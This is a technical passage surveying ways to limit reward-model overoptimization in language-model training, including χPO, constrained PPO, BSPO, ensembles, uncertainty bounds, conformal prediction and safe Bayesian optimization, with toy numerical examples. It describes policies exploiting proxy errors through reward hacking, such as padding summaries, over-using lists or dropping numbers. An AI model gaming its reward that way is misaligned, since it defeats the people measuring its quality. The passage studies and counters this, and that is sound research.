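They illustrate the difference with four possible responses. The reference policy writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The rest of the time, it writes a fourth response, worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a one-in-seven chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse the two. The table shows what the best policies for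 that mistaken reward model would do.

| β | KL penalty: share of bad rare response | KL penalty: true reward | Combined penalty: share of bad rare response | Combined penalty: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 4.9% | 0.48 |

With the right β, the KL penalty does nearly as well here as the combined penalty, whose main advantage is that choosing β too small does little damage.

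χPO implements the combined penalty with a small change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, with a shortfall proportional to √(C/n), where C is the coefficient of the policy used for comparison. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the best penalized policy, and that the rewards implied by the policies are bounded. Getting the best rate also requires a β that depends on unknown quantities. The guarantee contains a factor of e^(2R), which is over 20,000 if rewards span 5 points, so its exact size is a poor guide to real training. They also prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee if preferences can be circular, with people preferring a to b, b to c,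 and c to a.

They tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

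At the usual DPO settings (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO degrades far less than DPO under a weak penalty or long training, although it also got worse after four passes with β = 0.05. Comparing the two at equal β somewhat favors χPO, because the same β keeps its policy much closer to the reference. DPO might also have degraded less with a larger β.

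### Limits taken from measurements or from the training data

In 2023 Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed limiting the proxy reward instead of the distance. As Dai and colleagues describe the method, called constrained PPO, researchers first run experiments to find the proxy reward at which overoptimization seems to begin. Training then keeps the proxy reward below that threshold and the KL divergence small. If there are several reward models, each gets its own threshold.

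*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that constrained training usually enforces its limits by giving each constraint a multiplier, λ. The policy then maximizes its rewards plus λ times the constrained quantity, minus the KL penalty. For a fixed λ, the best policy again has a closed form. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ based on how far the policy violates the constraint.

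Of the methods so far, this one is closest to a numerical trust region, because someone has to measure the true reward to find the threshold. But they measure it beforehand, so the threshold has to remain valid in the new run. It would work perfectly for the engineer's line, because the true peak is at x = 2, where the line predicts 1.75, and no other setting has that prediction. With two inputs, a plane predicts 1.75 along an entire line of settings, and the true response can vary widely along it.

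Dai and colleagues saw this when they tested constrained PPO. The constraint held the proxy reward close to the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. They also found the training less stable, which they attribute to the multipliers.

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) tries to keep the policy within the reward model's training data. It also trains the reward model to predict the next token in the responses from that data. A token counts as supported if it has a positive probability in the data after the preceding text. During reinforcement learning, BSPO gives any unsupported token the lowest value a response could have, and calculates the values of supported tokens in the usual way. The reward model's predictions give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice someone has to choose a cutoff below which tokens count as unsupported.

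To check whether support is a useful boundary, they compared the proxy with the gold model on pairs of responses collected during training. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with only supported tokens, about the same as on the test set. They agreed on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported tokens, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training.

Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, using a gold model with 8 billion. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than with PPO, a KL penalty, constrained PPO or two kinds of reward-model ensemble. They prove that an idealized version of BSPO improves steadily until it reaches the supported policy that is best according to the reward model, but that model was still wrong about nearly a quarter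 of the supported pairs. They also note that prompts unlike those in the training data may have no supported response.

Wang and colleagues later got a much less favorable result when they tested BSPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a proxy that agreed with their gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Gold reward peaked at 0.96 with BSPO and 1.20 with plain PPO, even though the BSPO policy had moved farther by its peak, to a KL divergence of 42 compared with 27. The experiments used different models, data and proxies, and each group implemented the other methods itself and found that its own proposal worked best. So we don't yet know when a limit based on support helps.

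### Tempering best-of-n

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but n serves as one by limiting how much more likely any response can become. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can do as well as any method if n is chosen well and the reference policy meets a strict condition for covering good responses. Under weaker, more realistic conditions, it does worse than the best possible method, and its performance declines once n passes a certain point.

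They also prove a limit that applies to every method that relies on a reward model and samples from the reference policy. For any coefficient C of at least 16, there are cases where the method falls short of a policy with that coefficient by at least

¼ √(C s²)

With C = 25 and a mean squared error of 0.04, the shortfall is 0.25. More computation can't reduce it, because it comes from errors in the reward model.

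Their alternative to best-of-n applies the chi-squared penalty without further training. The best policy under that penalty gives no probability to responses whose reward is below a cutoff, and scales the probability of the others in proportion to how far their reward exceeds it. The algorithm approximates this policy by drawing responses from the reference policy and randomly accepting some of them, with a higher chance for those that score higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the new method rose and then stayed level.

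The table illustrates this by comparing best-of-n with the best policies under each penalty. It uses the simple proxy that ranks the bottom 99% of responses correctly but puts the worst ones in the top 1%. The proxy reward here is a response's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Share of outputs from the bad top 1% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 9.6% | 0.81 |
| Best of 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |
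| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.02 | 9.8% | 0.84 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.0002 | 75% | 0.25 |

Drawing more responses doesn't change the last three rows, since β fixes the policy that the sampling approximates. This is an advantage over best-of-n, where extra computation can do harm. But the kind of penalty matters much less in this example than its strength, and the right strength depends on where in the ranking the proxy goes wrong. No one can tell where that is from the proxy's scores alone, so someone has to check the true quality of some of the highest-ranked responses.

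## Can uncertainty estimates tell an optimizer where to stop?

An estimate of the reward model's error at each response could show whether a policy has moved towards those errors, which distance alone doesn't show. The optimizer could then go a long way before stopping, except where the predictions are unreliable.

### Maximizing a lower bound

Let f̂(x) be the prediction at x and s(x) its standard error. A cautious engineer can maximize the lower confidence bound

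L(x) = f̂(x) − k s(x)

instead of the prediction, where k sets the degree of caution. Researchers call this approach pessimism.

In the engineer's example, the true function is x − 0.25x², with six runs at −1, four at 0 and six at +1, and noise of 0.1. Suppose the end runs average exactly the true values, but the centre runs average −0.1 instead of 0, an error of two standard errors. The fitted quadratic is then −0.1 + x − 0.15x², which bends too little, so it peaks at x = 3.33 instead of x = 2.

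| x | Prediction | Standard error | Prediction minus two standard errors | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 1.26 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.46 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 3.33 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Plain maximization leads to 3.33, which is worse than staying at the edge of the data. With k = 2 the engineer stops at 1.9, which is so close to the true peak only by luck. Caution can also make the result worse. If the centre runs had averaged exactly 0, plain maximization would have found the peak, and the engineer with k = 2 would have stopped at 1.4, where the true value is 0.91.

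The rule comes with a guarantee if the prediction error is at most k s(x) at every candidate. Let x̂ be the candidate with the highest lower bound. For any other candidate x,

f(x̂) ≥ L(x̂) ≥ L(x) ≥ f(x) − 2k s(x)

The last step holds because the prediction at x is at most k s(x) too low. The chosen setting is therefore at least as good as its lower bound, and it falls short of any other setting by at most 2k times that other setting's standard error. If the data determine the value of one good setting precisely, the engineer will get one nearly as good. Under plain maximization, the possible shortfall also depends on the standard error at the chosen setting, which may be far outside the data.

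The condition "at every candidate" requires a wider interval than a condition at one candidate would. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate has about a 95% chance of containing the true value at one setting picked in advance. For a quadratic in one input with a known noise level, k, the number of standard errors, has to be 2.8 to give the same chance of containing the true value at every setting at once.

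Intervals that are right on average over the data don't meet the condition. Suppose 10,000 candidates are equally good, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With k = 2, the lower bound is below the truth for about 98% of them, so the intervals would pass a held-out test. But the optimizer picks the candidate with the highest estimate, which is one of the 2% for which the bound fails. Because of the optimizer's curse, that estimate is 3.85 too high on average, so its lower bound is still 1.85 too high.

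### Gaussian processes

The engineer's standard error takes the polynomial's form as given. A Gaussian process assumes only that nearby settings have similar results. Before any measurement, it treats the function's values as jointly normal, commonly with covariance

cov(f(x), f(x′)) = τ² e^(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

Here τ is the prior standard deviation, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two settings must be before their values are nearly unrelated. Let K be the matrix of covariances among the measured settings, and c the column of covariances between those settings and x. After the measurements, the variance at x is

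s²(x) = τ² − c′(K + σ²I)⁻¹c

Far from the data, c shrinks to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean and the variance to its prior value, τ². With a single measurement at zero, noise of 0.1, and τ = ℓ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.10 at the measured setting, 0.80 one unit away and 0.99 two units away.

A polynomial's standard error keeps growing away from the data, while a Gaussian process's levels off, but both can keep an optimizer near the data. Far from the data, the Gaussian process's lower bound is the prior mean minus kτ everywhere. An optimizer that maximizes the lower bound won't choose a setting there if one near the data has a higher bound.

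This protection depends on the length scale ℓ. When ℓ rises from 1 to 5, the standard deviation two units from the data falls from 0.99 to 0.40, and runs packed into a short range may not show which length scale is right. Laboratories have used Gaussian-process variance to design enzymes that tolerate heat better and compounds that bind more strongly to a target. However, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, find it unclear what the variance guarantees in practice.

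### Leverage on a network's features

Write a reward model's score as φ′e, where e lists the response's features and φ their weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate its uncertainty from the features alone:

U = b √(e′M⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ ee′

The sum runs over both responses in every training comparison, λ is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b depends on the data and the chosen confidence level.

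When λ = 0, the quantity under the root is the leverage of the new response. If the features of the training responses are the rows of a matrix X, then Σ ee′ is X′X, so the quantity is e′(X′X)⁻¹e, and b takes the place of the engineer's σ. The calculation also takes little compute, since a laboratory can work out M⁻¹ once. With 4,096 features, each response then takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than running a network with 7 billion parameters takes.

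The analogy is imperfect because comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. Suppose the two responses in every training pair are equally long, but lengths vary from pair to pair. Then we can't learn from the comparisons how much length should count. M still contains plenty of variation in length, so U is calculated as if the weight on length were well known.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the true reward differs from the prediction by at most U plus a constant. The constant is an upper limit on model bias, the error that no choice of weights would remove. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response, but the bias itself can be much larger for some responses than for others.

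The simplest way to use U is to subtract it from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues prefer to apply the caution to the policy as a whole. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of good reference responses, such as human-written ones. The policy's lowest plausible advantage over the reference responses, before any KL penalty, is

φ̂′g − b √(g′M⁻¹g)

where φ̂ is the fitted list of weights. This is less pessimistic than penalizing responses separately. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of response equally often, and their features differ from the reference average by equal amounts in opposite directions. An error in the weights that overrates one kind underrates the other by the same amount, so the policy's average reward stays correct. Separate penalties would charge for both.

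One test of the uncertainty estimate U used a 7-billion-parameter proxy trained on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. During PPO against the proxy, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well on Reddit summaries, and using five models didn't help. KL divergence from the initial policy also usually rises during training, so the rise in U doesn't by itself show that U adds information beyond that distance.

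They then trained policies with reward models fitted to human preferences. GPT-4 and human labelers compared the policies, and the table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the policy named first.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Whole-policy method against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| Whole-policy method against PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |

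The lead over PPO on summaries falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses, so those responses seem to account for much of the lead.

### Ensembles of reward models

The most common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train several networks that differ in some random choice and measure how much they disagree. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tried this on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. Gleave and Irving started every reward model from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained all its weights on a random half of the comparisons.

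They first used the disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. At each step the program drew 16 pairs and requested a label for the one on which the ensemble disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen pairs.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving treated a reward model trained on all the data as ground truth and measured how well disagreement predicted each ensemble's errors. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were still well calibrated on average, so good calibration doesn't mean that uncertainty estimates can identify individual errors. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The study didn't optimize anything against these ensembles.

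Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) got much better results using ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five proxies, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed. The researchers combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

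The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. All the ensembles beat the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward never declined when the ensemble used the lowest score or a variance penalty, but it did decline with noisy labels when the ensemble used the mean. The mean offers less protection because one member's large overestimate can still raise it.

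With PPO and no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required β = 0.2, and the policy ended with a much lower gold reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But when one of them picked the best of several responses, models from other pretraining runs rated its choice much lower than models from the same run did.

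They therefore compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles from a single run. They used best-of-n to choose Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model compared these with the initial policy's summaries. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. The more cautious rules for combining scores usually did no better than the mean.

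Combining scores also raises a problem, because comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point. If one member scores two responses 0 and 1 while another scores them 11 and 10, the lowest score always comes from the first member, and the second member's opposite ranking has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by training each model so that its scores for the two responses in a pair sum to nearly zero.

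Even the varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of the dialogue responses in the data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

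The members of an ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong if they share errors. Suppose each of five members has an error with variance 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The members' scores will typically differ from one another with a standard deviation of only 0.45, while the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.92. Adding infinitely many members would reduce the standard deviation of the mean's error only to 0.89. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it becomes as good as one trained on the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased. They also show that shared errors continue to do harm as the ensemble grows.

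In a later test by Wang and colleagues, ensembles did worse than plain PPO, which had no protection. The gold reward peaked at 0.94 with the mean of several reward models, 1.00 with a variance penalty, and 1.20 with plain PPO. The two studies conflict, possibly because Coste and colleagues mainly compared gold rewards at the end of training, while Wang and colleagues compared the peaks. An ensemble may prevent a late decline without raising the peak, which would make it most useful to a laboratory that can't tell when the gold reward has peaked.

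### Deriving the rule from a distribution over rewards

The choice among mean, lowest score and variance penalty can look arbitrary. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They give each response a probability distribution p over its possible rewards, then imagine an adversary who may replace p with any distribution Q at a cost of β KL(Q ‖ p). The lowest value the adversary can achieve, counting that cost, is

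−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is an average over p. A very large β makes any change too expensive, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero it gives the lowest possible reward. If p is normal with mean μ and variance v, it equals μ − v/(2β), the variance-penalized rule.

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score a response 2, and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

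| β | Exact formula | Variance-penalized rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

At β = 0.2, the variance penalty lowers the score well below any member's score. The scores here fall into two clusters, so the normal approximation is poor.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty's own β in the formula to avoid tuning the size of the variance penalty, though they note that the two constants serve different purposes. They ran no experiments, and the derivation is useful only if p reflects the reward model's real errors. An ensemble of five gives a rough estimate at best, since the sampling error in its variance alone is about 71%.

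Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward instead of a single score. They use held-out ratings to adjust the width of the resulting intervals, and the policy takes a smaller step where the interval is wide. They multiply each response's advantage in GRPO by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that response)

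which has the same form as the shrinkage factor for noisy estimates.

Shrinkage weakens the push towards a doubtful response without reversing it. In one of their examples, a padded answer scores 20 and a helpful one scores 8, in a group of four with an average of 9. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. A weight of 0.1 would cut the padded answer's advantage to about 0.17, which is still positive. The helpful answer's advantage would still be negative, because the method doesn't change the group's average. A lower confidence bound could reduce the padded answer's score to below the helpful one's.

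Pan and colleagues report experiments only on prediction. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, their model explained 54%, 79% and 98% of the variation in ratings on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best of the other methods. Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of policy training to future work and warn that the intervals may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the calibration data.

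### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues argue that these methods are pessimistic about the wrong thing. Suppose the errors in a prompt's rewards sum to at most δ across all responses. A policy's worst-case value is then its average predicted reward minus δ times the probability of its most likely response. This penalty doesn't depend on which response is most likely, so it favors spreading probability across responses.

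They propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead, the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same set of errors. For example, suppose three responses have predicted rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ = 1.

| Objective | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best worst-case value | 50% | 50% | 0% |
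| Smallest worst-case regret | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing regret gives at least as high a true reward as maximizing worst-case value, provided the proxy ranks all responses correctly. But when the ranking is correct, maximizing the proxy directly does best, because it picks the response with the highest true reward. The theorem is therefore of little use for proxies that rank bad responses at the top, which are the ones that cause overoptimization.

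The experimental evidence is more relevant. In the same test as the ensembles, the gold reward peaked at 0.79 when the policy was trained on worst-case value and at 1.43 when it was trained on regret. PPO and GRPO peaked between the two. The version that reached 1.43 raised δ as the KL divergence grew, while a simpler version reached only 1.17. The researchers set the starting δ by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a pilot sample, and they also used the stronger model to tune the other settings. A laboratory would need a comparable source of truth to do the same. The test also used only a small policy.

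### Intervals for points the optimizer chose

Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's observed errors, so it doesn't need to assume the model has the right form. Suppose a laboratory has 999 measured designs that were not used to fit the model. It ranks the model's absolute errors on them and uses the 900th smallest as the half-width of every interval. If a new design comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

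Designs that an optimizer proposes don't come from the same source as the measured designs. The standard remedy is to weight each measured design by its coverage ratio. Fannjiang and colleagues address the further complication that the optimizer uses a model fitted to the data, so the new source depends on the measurements. Their method tries possible measured values for the new design. For each value, it leaves out one data point at a time, refits the model and works out which designs the optimizer would then have proposed. A laboratory with enough data can avoid this repeated refitting by fitting the model to one part of the data and calibrating on the rest.

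They tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein that another group had already measured. They fitted a model to between 96 and 384 variants, then drew new designs with probability proportional to e^(λ × prediction). This is the best KL-penalized policy with β = 1/λ when the reference policy picks variants at random. The intervals were meant to contain the true brightness 90% of the time. For blue fluorescence they never did so more than 92.4% of the time, so they were hardly wider than necessary.

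The intervals also gave a usable stopping point. For red fluorescence, the predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but the chance that an interval lay entirely above the brightness of one natural parent protein started to fall once λ exceeded 2. For blue fluorescence, that chance was still rising at λ = 6. A laboratory looking only at the predictions would have had no reason to choose a lower λ for red than for blue.

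Far from the data, the method may return an infinitely wide interval. In the 999-design example, this happens when the new design has more than a tenth of the total weight. If the measured designs' weights average 1, a new design reaches that limit when the optimizer makes it about 111 times as likely as the original source did. In a second experiment, with a neural network and millions of measured virus proteins, more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals at the strongest setting. For long texts, where coverage ratios can be enormous, nearly every interval would be infinite.

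The 90% guarantee also holds only on average over repeated datasets and designs. If a laboratory draws 1,000 designs and makes only the one with the highest lower limit, the guarantee doesn't cover that design, because the laboratory has selected again.

### What the estimates leave out

Because a standard error leaves out model bias, so does a lower bound built from it. For the line fitted to eight runs at −1 and eight at +1, the lower bound is

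L(x) = −0.25 + x − 0.025k √(1 + x²)

This keeps rising with x for any k below 40. With k = 2 it reaches 3.54 at x = 4, where the true value is 0. An ensemble of lines fitted to resampled data would agree with one another just as closely. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly criticize methods such as Zhang and colleagues', which account for having too few comparisons but not for flaws in the features the network learned in pretraining.

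One reply is to use more varied models. An engineer who included both the line and a strongly curved quadratic would see them disagree beyond x = 1. For language models, Gleave and Irving recommend pretraining several models, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this. But their five pretraining runs still shared a design, a source of text and a set of comparisons. Training varied models also takes a lot of compute, and models that are too small may disagree for reasons unrelated to the error that matters, as those in the 3-billion-parameter ensemble seem to have done.

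A wider prior can allow for missing terms without training more models. Suppose the engineer gives the line's missing curvature coefficient a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation t. The prediction stays the same, but its variance grows by t²(x² − 1)². The table shows the choice with k = 2.

| t | Chosen x | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit | Falls without limit |
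| 0.10 | 2.50 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Even a rough allowance for curvature is much better than none, because it stops the search. But where the search stops depends on the engineer's assumption, and with t = 0.10 the lower bound is still too high. For a reward model, someone would have to know which kinds of error to allow for, such as overrating answers that contain lists. Training a conservative objective model avoids that choice by treating whatever the optimizer finds as overrated.

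The remaining reply is to check the estimates at the points the optimizer favors. A laboratory can do some of this before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the true gain from the best KL-penalized policy equals the covariance, over the reference policy's responses, between the true reward and the weight e^(r/β)/Z, where r is the proxy reward and Z is the average of e^(r/β). A laboratory that has judged a sample of those responses can therefore estimate the gain for each β and stop weakening the penalty when the estimate begins to fall. The judgements need to concentrate on the responses with the highest proxy rewards. If proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top 7% of responses have half the total weight when β = 0.1, and the top 0.7% do when β = 0.01.

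During training, the laboratory can audit the policy by having judges compare its responses with the reference policy's. Suppose the cautious reward implies that the policy should win at least 70% of the time. With 200 comparisons, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so a result of 60% would be strong evidence that the lower bound is too high. The judges should be more careful than the original labelers, or at least different people, so that they are less likely to share the labelers' biases.

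## How much does it help to collect new data along the way?

A laboratory that audits a policy can also use the judges' comparisons to correct its reward model. The engineer can likewise use new runs to correct the fitted line. The line fitted to runs at x = −1 and x = +1 predicts 2.75 at x = 3 and keeps rising. To check it, the engineer centres a new experiment on x = 2, with six runs at 1, four at 2 and six at 3. Apart from noise, the true function x − 0.25x² gives 0.75, 1.00 and 0.75 at these points. A line through the two ends is flat, and the higher results in the middle show a peak that a straight line cannot represent.

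New runs around the point of interest turn extrapolation into interpolation. A quadratic fitted to 16 runs at x = −1, 0 and +1 has a standard error of 0.20 at x = 2, compared with 0.05 for the same number of runs at x = 1, 2 and 3. But collecting new measurements takes resources, and some of them may be at bad settings.

### Experimenting on a working plant

Box (1957) argued in *Evolutionary Operation* that a factory should produce both its product and information about how to improve it. Technical staff were scarce, so he designed a method that plant workers could run during normal production. They make small planned changes to the settings, batch after batch, and move the process to new settings when the results justify it.

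In *EVOPeration*, Roesler (2007) explains the routine with an invented chemical plant. The workers vary temperature and time around the current settings, making one batch at each of four corners and one at the centre. These five batches are a cycle. The plant's yield varies by about 1.6 percentage points from batch to batch. After one cycle, the difference in yield between the hot and cold corners has a standard error of 1.6 points, which could easily hide a real effect. After five cycles, called a phase, the standard error is 0.7 points.

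Small changes limit the harm, but they also make the effects harder to detect. Suppose the workers make n batches, half at a distance h below the current setting and half at h above it. The slope then has a standard error of σ/(h√n), so reaching a standard error of s takes

n = σ²/(h²s²)

batches. If the surface bends downward with curvature c, each batch loses ch² on average compared with the current setting. The total loss is nch² = cσ²/s², which doesn't depend on h. With the engineer's curvature of 0.25, noise of 0.1 and a target of s = 0.05, four runs at h = 1 lose 0.25 each, while 400 runs at h = 0.1 lose 0.0025 each. Both experiments lose 1 in total.

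The smaller changes keep any single batch from being very bad, which matters when a plant has to throw bad batches away, but they take longer. Zoque, in *Evolutionary Operation (EVOP)*, warns plastics manufacturers that the method takes far more trials than an ordinary experiment and that one phase can last several weeks. However, the plant would have made most of these batches anyway. Bacon (1967), in *Application of EVOP and Other Optimization Techniques to Processing Plants*, contrasts this with ordinary optimization programs, which often reduce a plant's production as well as requiring technical effort.

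Small changes don't guarantee safety. O'Reilly's *Evolutionary Operation*, a textbook chapter, says only that the share of defective units will "hopefully" not rise. *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) adds a guarantee by keeping the centre of the experiment far enough inside the plant's limits. For example, if a one-unit change in the settings can raise the pressure by at most 3 bar, an engineer who plans changes of up to 0.2 units should keep the pressure at the centre at least 0.6 bar below the limit.

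Experimental results can also go out of date. Box (1984), in *Gwilym Jenkins, Experimental Design and Time Series*, recalls working on a chemical process whose best temperature drifted as its catalyst decayed, so the experiment had to keep running. The plan was to vary the temperature in a sine wave of amplitude a around its mean m. If f(T) is the yield at temperature T, multiplying the measured yield by the same sine wave and averaging over whole cycles gives roughly a²f′(m)/2. The controller would raise the mean temperature if this value was positive and lower it if it was negative.

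### Why an experimenter should seek uncertainty

Bayesian optimization is for problems where each measurement is expensive but a bad result does little harm. After each measurement, a program refits a model that comes with standard errors, usually a Gaussian process, and uses it to choose the next setting. One common rule is to maximize the upper confidence bound

U(x) = f̂(x) + k s(x)

where f̂ is the prediction and s its standard error. This is optimism, and it is the lower-bound rule with the sign reversed.

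The engineer's misfitted quadratic, −0.1 + x − 0.15x², shows why the sign should change. Suppose the equipment can run at any setting from −1 to 4. The table shows the setting selected by each of three rules, and where the fitted peak moves if the engineer makes one run at that setting and refits the quadratic. The table leaves out noise in the new run.

| What the engineer maximizes | Setting | True value there | Fitted peak after one run there |
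|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction minus two standard errors | 1.9 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Prediction | 3.33 | 0.56 | 2.05 |
| Prediction plus two standard errors | 4 | 0.00 | 2.02 |

The true peak is at 2. The optimistic rule picks 4, which is the worst setting to adopt but the best one to measure. Noise of 0.1 in a run at 4 would shift the fitted peak by about 0.05, compared with about 0.3 for a run at 1.9. After the run at 4, the optimistic rule picks about 2.1 for the next run, where the true value is almost 1.

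Niranjan Srinivas and colleagues analysed this rule for Gaussian processes in 2010. Suppose the prediction error is at most k s(x) everywhere, and let x* be the true best setting and x̃ the one with the highest upper bound. Then

f(x*) ≤ U(x*) ≤ U(x̃) ≤ f(x̃) + 2k s(x̃)

A chosen setting can therefore be much worse than the best only if its standard error was large, and measuring there reduces that error, so the engineer can't keep making the same large mistake. Under pessimism, the possible shortfall depends instead on the standard error at the best setting. That guarantee is better when the data are fixed, because no later measurement will correct an overestimate.

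New measurements can also reveal that a formula is wrong. An engineer who still believed in the straight line would choose x = 4, and one run there would show that something was badly wrong.

Optimism is much less practical with many inputs. Far from the data, a Gaussian process has the same high upper bound everywhere, so the program has to rule out one unfamiliar region after another. If each run covers one cell of a grid with four cells along each side, covering the grid takes four runs with one input and about a million with ten. Almost every possible string of text is unfamiliar to a reward model, and most are gibberish, so a laboratory that sent its judges the most uncertain strings would mostly collect judgments of gibberish. It makes more sense to choose uncertain responses that a policy might plausibly write.

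### Exploring only where it is safe

Sometimes the measurement itself can do harm. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimization that measures only settings it can show to be safe. It starts from at least one setting that is known to be safe. It also needs a limit L on how fast the result can change with distance. If the lower confidence bound at a safe setting x is l(x), and results must stay above a threshold h, then every setting within

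(l(x) − h)/L

of x is safe too. Among the safe settings, SafeOpt picks out those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, and measures the most uncertain one.

Suppose any result below 0.5 ruins the engineer's equipment. The true function changes by at most 1 per unit between 0 and 4, so L = 1. In the table, measurements have no noise and each step is as large as the rule allows.

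| Setting measured | Result | Margin above 0.5 | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
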